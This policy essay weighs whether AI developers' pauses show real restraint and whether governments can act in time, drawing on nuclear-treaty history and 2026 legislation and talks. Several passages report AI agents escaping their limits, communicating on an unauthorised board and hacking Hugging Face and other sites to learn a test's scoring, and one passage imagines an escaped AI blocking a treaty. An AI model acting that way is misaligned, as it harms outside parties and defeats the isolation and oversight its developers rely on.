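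Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company would give up part of its lead for safety. After an incident, a company willing to do so might pause 95 per cent of the time, and a selfish one 80 per cent. A pause should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent. Without an incident, the willing company might delay a major model 40 per cent of the time and the selfish one 10 per cent, so a delay should raise the estimate to 80 per cent. But if selfish companies announce such delays 25 per cent of the time, because they often miss their schedules and call it caution, the estimate should rise only to about 62 per cent.

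OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is plausible, since it stopped work on its best models without knowing what its rivals were doing. But its systems had repeatedly escaped their limits, and it needed to repair them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because it acted on test results before the model reached the public. Even so, a model that exceeds its authority is a defective product, and letting customers discover that might have cost OpenAI more than the delay did.

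Anthropic offers a few stronger examples of restraint. In 2022 it kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, four months before Claude reached the public. Anthropic was then a small company with no established product, so it may have had other reasons to wait. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it released a model of the same class to the public in June. Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead of several months, though outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

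Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, announced on 30 November, is the best candidate for an example of self-restraint. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if he is not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

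Sceptics accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as a moral choice. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's share prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October and described it as protection against theft of the model. So Amodei did not invent the delay for his essay, but it was partly meant to protect Anthropic's most valuable property, which a selfish company would also do. Anthropic also had recent products to sell during the delay, since it had released new versions of its two most powerful models on 9 November.

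No frontier developer, in these cases or any other, has clearly let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety and then kept waiting, which would be the hardest test of restraint. A company that delays for six weeks when it has a three-month lead is still ahead afterwards, and Anthropic's revised policy already contemplated a pause by a company in that position. If a competitor overtakes Anthropic before January and Amodei is still dissatisfied with Anthropic's safeguards, he will have to decide whether to keep his promise to extend the delay, even though the policy no longer requires one.

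## Whether governments and rival states can act in time

A law can bind a company even if its leaders no longer want to keep their promises, and a treaty can bind its foreign rivals too. But governments have rarely given up a technology that might decide their next war, and they tend to write rules after a disaster. They may have less time to act on advanced AI than they had with earlier technologies.

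### The Baruch Plan

The boldest attempt to put a dangerous technology under joint control came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines this attempt for lessons about AI. Scientists began the campaign in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race. After Hiroshima, many American scientists organised to demand international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

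The following March, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every mine and plant with a military use. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none of them would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

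Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the proposal, made it harsher. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end, so they could withdraw early without losing much.

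Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have had to disarm first and trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan at the United Nations, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a much weaker successor.

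### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. One obstacle was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Suppose a completed agreement was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, and revealing its sites to a country that then withdrew was worth minus 40. It should have begun only if it thought the Americans were more than 80 per cent likely to finish, and neither country trusted the other that much.

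Inspection created a similar difficulty, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where to aim an attack. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory in any case. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

American leaders also expected to keep their monopoly for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. His confidence rested partly on an effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which was so secret that few people could question it. The Soviet test came just over three years after Baruch's speech. American officials now place similar confidence in computer chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building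 its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right, but a government sure of its lead has less reason to give it up in negotiations.

The history is also somewhat encouraging. Only ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, made it official policy to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a shocking enough technology can turn proposals that once seemed naive into serious policy. But they also found that much of the support was shallow. Some officials wanted negotiations mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed when they failed. After the negotiations did fail, several prominent people began to advocate force, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war. The United States did not attack,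 partly because its public was tired of fighting and it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

One case can't prove much, and AI differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies develop AI and already sell it around the world. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more, but nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. Governments in 1946 had also seen the bomb destroy two cities. But today's great powers know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider their interests less directly opposed.

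*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, points out that the same two rivals later reached the SALT agreements on nuclear arms. The first came in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal and each country could count the other's missile launchers by satellite. Zaidi and Dafoe had listed equal power among the changes that might have saved the Baruch Plan. SALT shows that bitter enemies can limit a weapon they both have, but the first agreement came 26 years after the Baruch Plan and left both countries with thousands of warheads.

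### Treaties that lasted

Three other treaties have done better and show what helps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Treaty and year it took effect | How easily others can detect cheating | Who has to cooperate | Cost of giving the technology up |
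|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970** | Fairly easily, since inspectors account for declared nuclear material | The few dozen countries able to build a bomb | Low for countries without bombs; five nuclear powers kept theirs |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1975** | With great difficulty, since it has no inspectors | Any country with good laboratories | Low, since generals doubted the weapons' usefulness |
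| **Montreal Protocol, 1989** | Easily, since scientists can measure the gases in the air | A small number of chemical companies and their governments | Moderate, and lower once companies had substitutes |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much detection matters. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat until after the Cold War. By contrast, when somebody resumed making a banned ozone-destroying gas in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

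The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had mixed success. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The treaty required most of its members only to forgo weapons they did not yet have.

A limit on advanced AI would resemble the nuclear treaty in some respects. Few organisations can train the most capable models, and inspectors could look for their data centres, though with less certainty than scientists have about gases in the air. The great difference is how much governments would have to give up. Refrigerators worked just as well with other chemicals, but a government that wants superintelligence has no substitute for it. Governments would give up less if an agreement restricted only systems more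 capable than today's, because people would keep what they already use. Such an agreement would also be easier to reach before anyone had a system to surrender.

### Whether warnings produce action

In late 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that events had already disproved an assumption in many stories about AI catastrophe, that society will hardly react until it is too late. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had warned of extinction, all before AI had done much harm. Barnett expected stricter rules as AI improved, because people would see it improving over several years, governments often listen to experts, and nobody wants to die. He put the chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models by 2035 at between 60 and 90 per cent. He worried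 more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order was one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, though the period his forecast covers won't end for years.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AI. A fire alarm tells people that there may be a fire and lets them leave the building without looking foolish. Others hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that moves governments or the public to act. Pessimists point to covid, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars without leading to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research on viruses. They doubt that an AI incident would achieve more.

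The comparison is disputed partly because governments did react to covid on an enormous scale. By April 2020 they had told about half of humanity to stay at home, and by the end of the year doctors were giving the first approved vaccines. Governments did much less to prevent the next pandemic. The World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the United States, and they postponed its rules on sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them. That same month, more than five years after the outbreak began, Trump ordered American agencies to suspend funding for the riskiest virus experiments.

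Covid was also an unclear warning about those experiments, because experts still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic. A government that is unsure what caused a disaster can reasonably doubt a proposed remedy. Investigators of an AI incident should have a better chance of finding the cause, because they may be able to read records of what the system wrote and did. But a warning can also prompt governments to hurry to build the technology. Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and their warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

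Wilkinson (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, takes a position between Barnett's and the pessimists'. Wilkinson expects real progress only after a crisis, citing Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crash as disasters that led to new rules, but warns that the opportunity for reform soon passes as attention moves on, and that some crises change nothing. On this view, covid shows that a warning can be wasted if governments have no agreed remedy ready, not that warnings are useless.

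### The incidents of 2026

The world had a fairly clear warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had got into other websites. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, these included an Australian government data portal, in an incident linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

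Nobody died in these incidents, and no government had to guess whether a machine was involved. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week later. The official responses came mainly in September and October:

- By 11 September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported.
- On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, according to the Associated Press.
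- On 25 September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.
- On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating AI companies.
- On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

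The Federal Trade Commission's investigation may not have been a response, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. None of the five measures required a developer to stop or change anything, and neither did the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. The companies' own pauses began sooner and had a more immediate effect.

Trump's position moved a little. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 19 November he told NBC that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, though he and Xi Jinping had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back.

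So far, the events of 2026 support Barnett's expectation that governments would pay attention and the pessimists' doubt that they would adopt binding rules. Within three months of a breach that most people never noticed in their daily lives, AI safety had reached the Security Council and a summit of the world's two most powerful leaders. A much more harmful incident might well produce binding rules, as Chatham House expects, but these incidents did the public too little harm to provide much evidence about that.

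### How fast institutions and AI move

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them while the technology was changing. The Act came into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, and most of its duties began later.

AI improved rapidly over a similar period. METR estimates how long a task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate rose roughly 200-fold in 35 months, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. If another law took 39 months, task length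 would grow more than 600-fold in that time at this rate. If it doubled every seven months, about the average since 2019, it would still grow nearly 50-fold.

These figures do not measure danger directly, because an AI could get much better at long programming tasks without being able to overpower anyone. METR also considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. But a legislator who drafts a rule for today's systems should still expect it to apply to very different ones.

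Governments can sometimes act much faster. The table shows how long four earlier efforts took, and when a similar effort would finish if it began in January 2027.

| Effort | Time taken | Finish if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents**, from the Chernobyl disaster to taking effect | 6 months | July 2027 |
| **Montreal Protocol**, from the start of formal negotiations to taking effect | 25 months | February 2029 |
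| **EU AI Act**, from proposal to taking effect | 39 months | April 2030 |
| **EU AI Act**, from proposal to its first duties for high-risk uses | 79 months | August 2033 |

Whether these dates are early enough depends on whose forecast is right. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that a weak form of general AI would arrive in August 2028 and a stronger one in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts that spring using a more demanding definition, and their median date was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. A new law that took as long as the AI Act's high-risk rules would take effect ten months after the later Metaculus date, but more than 16 years before the experts' median.

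In the treaty that quickly followed Chernobyl, countries agreed only to tell their neighbours about accidents that might affect them. A broader convention on running reactors safely did not take effect until October 1996, more than ten years after the disaster, and it has no penalties. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol quickly partly because it built on an earlier framework treaty and more than a decade of research. Governments that want a quick agreement on AI therefore need either modest aims or a draft that experts have already worked out.

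### Law in force in December 2026

The European Union has the most demanding law. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, though it can't stop the developer from training or using that model elsewhere. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review, six days before the first duties for high-risk uses were due to begin, and postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

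Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI development. Trump has tried to stop the states from passing their own laws, but California and New York have done so anyway. Since January 2026, California has required the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws would help a government understand the danger, but neither requires developers to get permission before training a more powerful model. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, which may make the new Congress more willing to legislate, although Trump could veto its bills.

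### The American and Chinese talks

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also promised a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

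The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid as they broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. But the September statements don't specify what counts as an incident or who answers at each end, and the investor Stephen Wu told the AFP news agency that the channel's value depends on both.

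Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise extends that principle to other major operations. No inspector could easily check either promise, because software that recommends an attack looks much the same as software that launches one.

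In Xi's own, broader account, the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

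The talks matter even without a treaty because each side learns what the other fears, but they are still far from joint control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is willing to hold them because he believes the United States is ahead, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right, the American confidence that made it easier to start talking may also make a deal harder to reach.

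### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can discuss that evidence. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (de Mooij, 2026) argues that the United Nations must lead on AI governance. The United Nations has a good claim to that role, since countries without frontier AI developers have few other forums in which to influence how AI affects them.

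Neither body can order a government or company to do anything. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China both have vetoes there, so either can block sanctions against itself. Baruch tried to remove the veto for nuclear weapons, and this contributed to his plan's failure. The scientific panel may still be useful, because governments can't agree on a limit while they disagree about what AI can do. An assessment that both Washington and Beijing accept would give them a starting point.

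### Whether binding agreement is close to impossible

Chatham House's paper says that present politics make binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible". According to the paper, the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, while China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential models and training methods. Smaller powers want access to AI more than they want rules, and international institutions can't enforce much. Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. In 2023 Britain gave its new AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than the big private laboratories spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, partly because the companies own most of the evidence.

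Events since March have weakened only part of this case. Chatham House wrote that competition had brought global discussions to a standstill, but the two main rivals are now talking. Its central point still holds, since neither has accepted any binding limit or inspection. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, replies that people who look only at the rivalry overlook many forums in which countries already cooperate on AI. That is a fair correction about cooperation in general, but those forums work mainly on using AI to solve shared problems and would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

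A better reply is that governments mostly lack willingness, which can change faster than ability. In November the American government restricted the sales of Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, because it thought national security required it. A government that can keep a company's best chips out of a market of 1.4 billion people can also limit how many chips go into one training run at home. International control of the atomic bomb took only ten months to go from a scientists' cause to American policy in 1946. If leaders came to believe that losing control of AI would ruin them too, the race would look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

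This reply doesn't remove China's objection to inspectors, which resembles Stalin's. But China objects to showing inspectors the models themselves, and a first agreement could rely on counting chips and watching data centres from outside. These checks would miss some cheating, as the early nuclear inspections did, but governments could strengthen the agreement later.

Chatham House wants governments to draft commitments now, so that they have something to sign in a crisis. Drafting takes little effort, and the treaties in the table suggest that it could save a year or more. The plan still relies on a crisis that is bad enough to change minds but leaves governments in control. Chernobyl was such a crisis, because a reactor can't interfere with treaty negotiations. An AI that had escaped its developers might be able to block a treaty in the six months after a disaster, so it makes sense to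 start with commitments that governments could accept after a smaller scare.
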